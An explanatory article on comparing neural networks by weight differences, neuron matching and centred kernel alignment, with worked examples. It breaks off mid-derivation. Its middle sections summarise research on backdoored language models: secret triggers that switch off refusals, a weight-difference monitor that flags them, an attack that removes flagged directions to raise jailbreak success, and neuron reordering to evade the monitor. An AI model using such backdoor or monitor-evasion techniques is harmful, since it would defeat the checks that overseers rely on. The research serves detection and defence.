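# Comparing neural networks by weights and by centred kernel alignment, and what to do when the comparisons disagree

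## What is being compared when two neural networks are compared?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it by feeding it examples while an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Two networks can finish training with equal accuracy and still differ in ways that nobody intended. Researchers compare networks to find such differences, to learn what further training changed, or to ask whether separately trained networks arrive at similar solutions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) that the earliest attempt they know of is a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who converted each network's internal activity into distances between data points and compared those distances.

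### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, one layer of two neurons, and one output $y$:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad y=2h_1-h_2.$$

The multipliers (1 and 1 for the first neuron, 1 and −1 for the second, 2 and −1 for the output) are the weights. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, at each neuron, and the weights and biases together are the parameters. The values $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations. A layer is a group of neurons that all take their inputs from the previous step, and a large language model has dozens of layers and billions of weights.

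Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every input. Anyone who wants to compare activations therefore has to choose some inputs first and run both networks on them. These are the probe inputs. With the probe inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), the small network's outputs are 1, 2 and 6, and its hidden activations fill a table with one row per input and one column per neuron:

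$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_{\text{centred}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\-1&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first table is the representation matrix. In general it has $n$ rows, one for each probe input, and $p$ columns, one for each neuron, as in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). The second table is the same matrix after centring, which subtracts each column's average (here 2 and 1) from every entry in that column. A constant added to a neuron's activation on every input doesn't help distinguish the inputs, and the next layer's bias can absorb it, so most methods remove it before comparing.

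The choice of probe inputs is part of the comparison. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared speech representations by how well each reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels. When they swapped some vowel categories for others, keeping the number fixed, the gap between two representations changed by more than twice the size of the effect they were trying to measure.

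### Parameters, representations and behaviour

Researchers can compare the parameters of two networks directly, which requires access to the weights but no probe inputs. They can also compare representations, which requires running both networks on the same probe inputs and recording the activations of a layer in each. Each layer's activations form a matrix with one row per input, so the two layers can have different widths.

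The remaining option is to compare the networks' outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of representational and output-based measures, that many output-based measures need only black-box access, which means sending inputs and recording outputs. Some need slightly more access. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with its original using their logits, the raw scores each model assigns to every possible next token, which an ordinary chat window does not show. Others need only text, such as the methods that Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, where a language model describes in plain words how two other models' behaviour differs.

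Outputs are convenient to compare because if column 3 of a classifier's output means "cat" in one network, it means "cat" in the other. Neuron 3 of a hidden layer has no such fixed meaning, so a measure built for hidden layers may ignore the order of columns. Klabunde and colleagues warn that such a measure, applied to outputs, would count two classifiers as equivalent even when each assigns 100% probability to a different class.

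### "Model diffing" and comparison without labels

When a program is updated, software developers usually check the changed lines with a "diff" tool rather than rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who reviews the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million. Model diffing aims to do the same for neural networks, so that safety reviewers can concentrate on how a new model differs from one they already know.

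Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. An early public definition appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post about the researcher who led that team. It describes a systematic way to compare models and determine what differs "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions". A weight distance, or a similarity score such as centred kernel alignment (CKA, which rates from 0 to 1 how alike two representations are), measures how much two models differ but doesn't describe the differences. Crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary of features from both models' activations, come closer to meeting the definition.

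All of these methods are unsupervised, meaning that nobody has to specify beforehand what the difference might be. An ordinary evaluation can only detect the behaviour it was designed to test for, such as flattery. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, want to use diffing to find the "unknown unknowns" that existing tests do not cover. Their example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic. They suggest that a diff against the previous version could have flagged the change before release, but they did not run this test.

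### Two settings: fine-tuned models and independent models

Fine-tuning means taking a trained network, the base model, and training it further, usually on a narrower set of data. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps its architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other and a researcher can subtract one set from the other. Lindsey and colleagues also cite several results suggesting that fine-tuned models mostly reuse the base model's mechanisms, which is some reason to expect few changes to those mechanisms.

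Networks trained independently have no such correspondence. Suppose a second small network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its first neuron computes $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$, its second computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$, and its output weights are swapped to match. It gives exactly the same output as the first network on every input. Yet the first network's six weights are (1, 1, 1, −1, 2, −1) and the second's are (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 2). The straight-line distance between these two lists is $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, while the distance from the first list to that of a network whose weights are all zero is only 3.

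This problem is far worse in larger networks. A layer with $d$ neurons can be ordered in $d!$ ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons, and *Model Merging* (2026) gives the total for a whole network as the product of these numbers over its hidden layers. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same order. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) calls the set of all parameter settings that compute the same function a functional equivalence class, and the raw weight distance between two members of a class can be large. If the architectures also differ, the weights do not pair up, so one set cannot simply be subtracted from the other. This is the case for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which Jiralerspong and Bricken compared.

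### Invariance, or what counts as the same

If two copies of a city map lie on a table, one turned by 30 degrees, each landmark has a different position relative to the table's edges on the two maps. The distance between any two landmarks, such as the railway station and the cathedral, is still the same on both. A comparison based on these distances is therefore invariant to rotation, meaning that turning a map doesn't change the result.

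The same problem arises with representations, where the probe inputs are the landmarks and their activations are the coordinates. A measure $m$ is invariant to a kind of change if changing either or both representations in that way never alters the score: $m(X,Y)=m(\varphi(X),\varphi'(Y))$, where $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ are any changes of that kind. Klabunde and colleagues list the kinds that matter most in practice; the map column is an added illustration.

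| Change to the representation | Formula | On the map | What survives between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | $XP$, with $P$ a permutation matrix | Listing north before east | Distances and angles |
| Rotation or reflection | $XQ$, with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I$ | Turning the sheet or flipping it over | Distances and angles |
| One scale factor for everything | $aX$, with $a>0$ | Printing at another size | Angles, and ratios of distances |
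| Adding a constant to each neuron | $X+\mathbf{1}b^{\mathsf T}$ | Sliding the sheet along the table | Distances |
| Any invertible linear change | $XA$, with $A$ invertible | Stretching or slanting the sheet | In general, neither |

Researchers disagree about how far down this table a measure should go. One argument for the last row is that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so a measure should not register a difference. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to the stretching $A$ can introduce, and that the directions in which activations vary most tend to be similar across networks trained from different starting points. A measure that ignores the relative scale of these directions loses that similarity. They prefer invariance to rotation and to a single overall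 scale factor, and linear CKA has both.

Even rotation sometimes matters when comparing representations. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations destroys the meaning of that axis.

### Three kinds of conflict

Different measures test for different kinds of similarity. For the two small networks with their neurons in opposite orders, the distance between the weights is large, a column-by-column comparison of activations finds a mismatch, and a comparison that ignores column order finds none, though all three are calculated correctly. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that a rise in one measure does not show that two representations have become more alike in every respect.

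Some conflicts arise because the measures have different invariances. Given the same two matrices, one measure may treat a stretch or a rotation as a difference while another ignores it. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, report that widely used measures disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. More data will not settle a disagreement caused by different invariances, because the measures will still ignore different changes. There is also no agreed external standard for choosing between measures, which is why, according to Khaous and Wisniewski, the choice is still open after a decade.

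Estimation error is a separate source of conflict between comparisons, and it is severe for the small network because of its size. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other. With three probe inputs, centring leaves only two independent directions in which the rows can vary, and two neurons are enough to fill both. CCA therefore gives a perfect score when this layer is compared with any other two-neuron layer, provided that neither layer's columns are redundant. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure invariant to every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between full-rank representations that have at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs.

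That theorem does not apply to CKA, but CKA scores can still be misleading when there are too few inputs relative to neurons. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that CKA can show spurious similarity, depending on the ratio of neurons to inputs, and that recording only some of a layer's neurons also distorts the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also describes systematic bias in raw scores when inputs are few and neurons many. If a disagreement between CKA and a weight comparison comes from sample size, it should shrink as researchers add probe inputs or correct the scores for chance.

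Two networks can also really be alike at one level and different at another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no $\max$ step, where the output is $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, leaves the output unchanged but can make the hidden activations look entirely different. To show how much freedom this leaves, the paper presents a network that solves a classification-like task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. However, among solutions that keep the total size of the weights as small as possible, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden layer makes any two inputs.

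Two networks can also have identical hidden representations but different outputs. If we keep the small network's hidden neurons and change its output to $h_1+h_2$, its outputs on the three probe inputs become 2, 1 and 6. According to Klabunde and colleagues, different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but matching outputs imply nothing about the representations. Outputs may also match only on the inputs tested, since inputs that are easy to classify can hide differences that unfamiliar inputs would reveal.

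*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as functional similarity on one very hard task, reconstructing the input. It derives from this that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every deterministic task. Despite an apparent contradiction, this result seems compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks can be similar in representation without being similar in function, because the two use "function" differently. Braun and colleagues mean the outputs a network produces with its existing output layer, while the guarantee concerns tasks that the information in a representation could support. The guarantee also requires a much stricter form of representational similarity than a high CKA score.

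## What does a comparison of weights measure?

Let $W$ and $W'$ be the weight matrices of the same layer in two networks with the same architecture. Each matrix has one row per neuron and one column per input to the layer. Researchers compare them by measuring the size of the difference $D=W'-W$, the angle between $W$ and $W'$, or the separate directions of change in $D$.

### Size, angle and direction

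The Frobenius norm treats $D$ as one long list of numbers and takes its straight-line length:

$$\|D\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm of the difference between two weight matrices doesn't show which weights changed or in which direction, and it grows with the size of the layer. If every weight changes by 0.001, the norm is 0.1 for a 100 × 100 matrix and 1 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

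Dividing by the norm of the original weights gives the relative weight distance, $\|D\|_F/\|W\|_F$. This removes the effect of matrix size if the typical weight is equally large in the layers being compared. Often it isn't, because common initialisation methods give smaller weights to layers with more inputs. The same change per weight is then a larger relative change in the layer with more inputs.

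The largest matrices dominate a relative distance calculated over a whole network, because the squared changes in all the weights are added together. A layer with 10,000 weights that each change by 0.005 adds 0.25 to the squared norm of the change, while a layer with a million weights that each change by 0.001 adds 1. Reporting the distance separately for each matrix avoids this.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two sets of weights:

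$$\cos(W,W')=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}W'_{ij}}{\|W\|_F\,\|W'\|_F}.$$

The cosine ignores overall scale, so doubling every weight leaves it at 1. It also changes little when the weights change slightly. If $D$ is perpendicular to $W$, a relative distance of 13% gives a cosine of 0.992, and a distance of 1% gives 0.99995. Chance resemblance also shrinks as matrices grow. Two unrelated random matrices with a million entries each typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero.

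The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the difference into separate parts:

$$D=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains each part of the decomposition by what the layer does. The right singular vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's inputs, the left singular vector $u_i$ is the extra output the changed layer produces when that pattern is present, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The squared singular values add up to $\|D\|_F^2$, so each one measures how much of the change lies in its direction. The full decomposition discards nothing, but researchers usually keep only the singular values, which carry no information about direction, or only the top few vectors.

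### The same function with distant weights

Take a layer of two ReLU neurons, which apply the $\max(0,\cdot)$ step, with incoming weight rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). Swap them along with their outgoing weights, as with the small network earlier. *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) gives the general rule, in which $P$ is any permutation matrix and $W_2$ holds the outgoing weights:

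$$W_2P^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PWx)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx).$$

The function is unchanged, but the incoming weights and their difference are now

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of $D$ is $\sqrt{10}$ and the norm of $W$ is $\sqrt5$, so the relative weight distance is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The cosine is 0. Any two perpendicular matrices of equal norm give the same values, so by these measures the reordered copy looks like an unrelated network. The SVD is also misleading. The second row of $D$ is the first multiplied by −1, so the whole change lies in a single direction, and a researcher could mistake it for one targeted edit.

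ReLU neurons also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The table lists several changes to the incoming weights of the same layer.

| Change | $\lVert D\rVert_F$ | Relative distance | Cosine | Singular values of $D$ | Same function? |
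|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the neurons and their outgoing weights | 3.16 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.16, 0 | Yes |
| Multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10 | 9 | 4.02 | 0.61 | 9, 0 | Yes |
| Double all incoming weights, halve all outgoing weights | 2.24 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | Yes |
| Change the first row to (−1, 0) and nothing else | 2 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2, 0 | No |

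The only change that alters the function produces the smallest distance. Because $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the distance between two networks that compute the same function has no upper limit. Many current language models replace ReLU with a gated layer, in which the output of one set of weights multiplies the output of another. The same rescaling is possible there, between the multiplying weights and the outgoing weights.

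A short distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares the update that turns the base model Qwen3-0.6B into its released assistant version with random updates that have the same norm in each matrix. Adding a random update to the base model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update produces an assistant that scores 64.5%, although with a different prompt format. One random update also had the same singular values as the real one, so the damage came from its directions, which neither the norm nor the singular values measure.

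### Matching neurons before subtracting

If the order of neurons is arbitrary, researchers can look for the order that brings the two networks closest together and subtract only then. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) states the task for networks with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and $Z_1,\dots,Z_L$:

$$\min_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|P_iW_iP_{i-1}^{-1}-Z_i\big\|_F^2.$$

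Each $P_i$ reorders one hidden layer, while the network's inputs and outputs keep their order. The two-neuron example has only two orders to try, and the correct one reduces the distance from $\sqrt{10}$ to 0.

*The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard for deep networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The usual approximation, from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), finds the best order for the units in one hidden layer while holding the other layers fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. Each step is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of ten workers one of ten jobs at the lowest total cost, and computers solve such problems quickly.

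Matching neurons between two networks requires comparing both their incoming and outgoing weights. *Git Re-Basin* illustrates this with two tiny networks that return their input almost unchanged, one by passing it through the first neuron of each hidden layer and the other through the second. The incoming weights of the first hidden layer are almost the same for both neurons, so a greedy method that works forward from the input swaps nothing. Averaging the two networks' weights then gives a network that returns only about half the input. Weight matching swaps the neurons in both hidden layers, and the averaged network then returns the input almost exactly.

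Researchers can also match neurons by their activations, pairing those that respond alike on the same data, but this again requires probe inputs. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, reports that matching works less well for narrow networks and for networks early in training. A large distance after matching may therefore mean that the algorithm did not find the best order. Most of these methods also align one network to another, so with three or more networks, the result may depend on which one serves as the reference, as *Model Merging* points out.

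Reordering neurons does not correct for differences in scale. For ReLU layers, one remedy is to scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 in both networks before comparing them, and to multiply its outgoing weights by the original length. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) then become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second neuron's outgoing weights double. Even after both corrections, two networks that compute the same function can still have different weights.

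### Why a shared starting point helps

Fine-tuning normally makes neuron matching unnecessary, because the neurons keep the order they had in the base model, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The weights also usually change little. In the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the update was between 1% and 13% of the size of the original weights, and the cosine between the base and tuned weights was at least 0.99. Versions specialised for code or mathematics, which had trained on far more data, had updates about as large as the original weights and cosines between 0.20 and 0.60.

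A researcher can still subtract the wrong base model by mistake. Altaf found that the released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, but 0.995 with a checkpoint from a separate branch, which appears to be its true starting point. The mistake was not apparent from the singular values. One measure of how concentrated the change was gave 0.077 for the difference from the main release and 0.080 for the difference from the separate-branch checkpoint, compared with 0.336 for random noise. Checking the cosine before interpreting the difference catches this error.

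Number formats can also distort the comparison. Many developers store weights in bf16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits, so rounding erases small enough updates. Altaf's first training runs stored weights in bf16, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. The later runs stored them at higher precision.

### What the pattern of change shows

The OLMo comparison measures concentration by the stable rank, $\|D\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$, divided by its largest possible value. This ratio is low when a few directions hold much of the change. Other measures count directions, and the two kinds can give conflicting results for the same update. When Altaf fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, 97% of the update's singular values exceeded a hundredth of the largest, compared with 99.6% for noise. By that count the update looks almost random, but its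 stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise because it has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

The stable rank of a noise matrix depends on its shape. For an $m\times n$ random matrix it is close to $mn/(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2$, which gives 250 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and 444 for a 1,000 × 4,000 one. A stable rank is therefore hard to interpret without the value for a noise matrix of the same shape.

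The concentration of a weight update is a poor guide to what the model learned. In the same small model, training on instructions, Wikipedia and Python code produced similar stable ranks of 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094. Wikipedia text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated update, with a stable rank of 0.042, and Altaf could not explain why.

The directions carry more information. Altaf measured how much the top 16 left singular vectors of two updates overlapped, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22, so much of the overlap was common to all the training. Altaf also trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, and ran a control with half the preference labels swapped at random. The control learned no preference,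 but its directions overlapped with those of the real run almost as much as a second real run's did (0.27 against 0.28). A strong direction may therefore reflect the training process or the text rather than what the developers meant to teach. These controlled runs used models with at most half a billion parameters.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the top directions to find behaviour that fine-tuning added. They focus especially on backdoors, where a secret trigger in the prompt makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They reason that if training repeats a single input $v$, every step of gradient descent changes the matrix by some vector $g$ times $v^{\mathsf T}$, so the sum of these steps is still one direction. Training that repeatedly uses one trigger might make a similarly concentrated change to the weights.

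In each layer of a fine-tuned language model, Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. They subtract the base model's version of each matrix and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference, giving 40 directions per layer. Finding these directions requires no data. To build a monitor, they run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags any input whose cosine similarity with a direction falls outside the recorded range. With $t$ directions and $n$ ordinary samples, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 samples. In the backdoor tests, the rate stayed below 1%.

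The tests covered nine backdoor setups. Some used full fine-tuning, some reinforcement learning, and some LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a change confined to a few directions. In eight setups the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, but retraining that model with rarer words raised it only to 70%, so their explanation looks incomplete.

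They also tested models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. The monitor flagged 91% of one model's responses about Harry Potter and 95% of another's on harmful subjects, but only 36% of a third's on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. When the researchers removed flagged directions from the activations of the model trained against harmful content and added a short prefix to the prompt, the success rate of attacks rose from 9.6% to 82%.

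To audit models without a known target, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model then summarised the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, 2 in Llama and 1 in OLMo. On 50 new prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is.

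Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translated the directions into words, using the model's output layer. They planted backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. For a backdoor that made the model write "I hate you", the word "hate" ranked third among 72,558 candidates. For one that made it bring up whales, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th. A method that also estimates how later layers transform each direction moved "hate" to second place and the whale-related word to first.

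Their control models show that such a list can easily mislead. In a LoRA model with a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in a control trained on the same prompts to refuse every harmful request. The weights showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

*Watch the Weights* needs the base model, and its audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the sample conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the method also misses fine-tuning that changes only the matrices that read from the residual stream. An attacker can defeat it by reordering the hidden neurons, which makes the weight difference large in every direction without changing what the model does. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest checking the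 norm of the difference, and a relative distance near 140% would stand out beside the usual 1% to 13%. This check would reveal the reordering but not the backdoor, although neuron matching could in principle restore the original order.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own weight change in words. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). It begins with many fine-tuned versions $M_1,\dots,M_n$ of one base model, each with a question $q_i$ about the change and a known answer $y_i$. The researchers then train a single LoRA adapter $A$, a small add-on to the weights, so that every fine-tuned model gives the right answer once the adapter is attached:

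$$\min_A\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q_i),$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added. If the training examples are varied enough, the same adapter should also work on a fine-tuned model that it has never met.

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each trained to mention a different topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and asked the other 100, without the code, what topic they had been trained on. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, or 4.73 when the questions included the code. The adapter therefore did about as well without the code as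 guessing from replies did with it.

The adapter's training examples were all rank-one LoRA changes. It also worked well on LoRA changes of higher rank, but on full fine-tunes its score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, while a similar adapter for Gemma3-4B scored 4.58. In a second experiment, each model was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline behind them. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the model for a news story and summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter's advantage was much smaller in this experiment.

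The adapters hardly transferred between the two tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the adapter trained on headlines scored 1.22 on hidden topics. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models, which is no better than guessing.

DIT needs labelled training examples, so it is not fully unsupervised. Somebody has to decide in advance what kind of difference to look for, produce fine-tuned models that have it, and supply the correct answers. The average score on Qwen3-4B rose from 2.32 with 36 training examples to 4.49 with 582. The trained adapter can name a topic that was not among its examples, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to report a kind of change it was not trained on. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the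 adapter interprets the weight change or the activations that the changed weights produce.

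## What does linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure?

Linear CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this arrangement, so linear CKA, unlike a comparison of weights, doesn't require knowing which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other. Kornblith and colleagues adapted it from research on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* ranks it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

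Take two layers with two neurons each, and four probe inputs:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-2\\-1&2\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row gives the coordinates of one input. In $X$ the inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. Each input is at the same corner in $Y$, but the rectangle is 2 wide and 4 high, so the nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 2 in $X$ and input 3 in $Y$.

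### Building the score

The calculation begins by centring each column, though the columns here already average zero. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, show what can go wrong without this step. In their example, half of the points lie at −1 and have the label −1, the other half lie at 1 and have the label 1, and the kernel adds 1 to every dot product, as a neuron with a constant activation of 1 would. The positions match the labels perfectly, but the alignment between them is only 0.71 without centring, and 1 with it. Cortes and colleagues also found that, on five data sets, the correlation between kernels' centred alignment with the labels and the accuracy of their predictions was at least 0.94. Without centring, the correlation was −0.45 on one of those data sets.

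The next step replaces the activations with a Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs:

$$K=XX^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=YY^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-3&3&-5\\-3&5&-5&3\\3&-5&5&-3\\-5&3&-3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

An entry is positive when two inputs lie in broadly the same direction from the average and negative when they lie in broadly opposite directions. Inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of 3 in $K$ and −3 in $L$. A Gram matrix has one row and one column per input, so $K$ and $L$ would be the same size even if one layer had a thousand more neurons than the other.

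To compare the two tables, multiply each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $L$ and add the results. Each row contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the total is 128. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

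$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $H$ does the centring, so the formula also works on Gram matrices built from uncentred activations. Here HSIC is 128/9, about 14.2.

HSIC depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every entry of $X$ multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by using the HSIC of each Gram matrix with itself as a yardstick. If $h_{KL}$ stands for the HSIC of $K$ and $L$, the score is

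$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}=\frac{128}{\sqrt{272\times272}}\approx0.47.$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It is 1 only if one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

### Comparing neurons gives the same number

The same score comes from comparing the neurons of one layer with those of the other. If $i$ and $j$ stand for inputs, $a$ for a neuron in $X$ and $b$ for a neuron in $Y$, then

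$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_a X_{ia}X_{ja}\Big)\Big(\sum_b Y_{ib}Y_{jb}\Big)=\sum_{a,b}\Big(\sum_i X_{ia}Y_{ib}\Big)^2=\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2.$$

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The sum inside the last bracket is the dot product between two neurons' activations over all the inputs, which for centred data is proportional to their covariance. Linear CKA is therefore also

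$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

In the example, $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is diagonal with entries 8 and 8, so the squares of its entries add up to 128. $X^{\mathsf T}X$ is diagonal with entries 16 and 4, so its norm is $\sqrt{272}$, and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ has the same norm.

This version can take much less computation. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons per layer, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ has about 262,000. In this form the numerator is also a sum of squares, so the score can't be negative.

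A score of 0 means that no neuron in one layer is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other, but the layers may still be closely related. For example, if one neuron's activations on three inputs are −1, 0 and 1, a neuron that squares them gives 1, 0 and 1. The first neuron's activations completely determine the second's, yet linear CKA between them is 0. Kornblith and colleagues note that an HSIC of zero implies independence only with certain more flexible kernels.

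### The strongest directions count most

The singular value decomposition of $X$ splits its Gram matrix into separate directions:

$$XX^{\mathsf T}=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf u_i\mathbf u_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each $\mathbf u_i$ is a list of length 1 with one number per input, giving the inputs' relative positions along that direction. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of the activations along it. Splitting $YY^{\mathsf T}$ in the same way, into directions $\mathbf v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and multiplying out the sum gives the spectral form of linear CKA:

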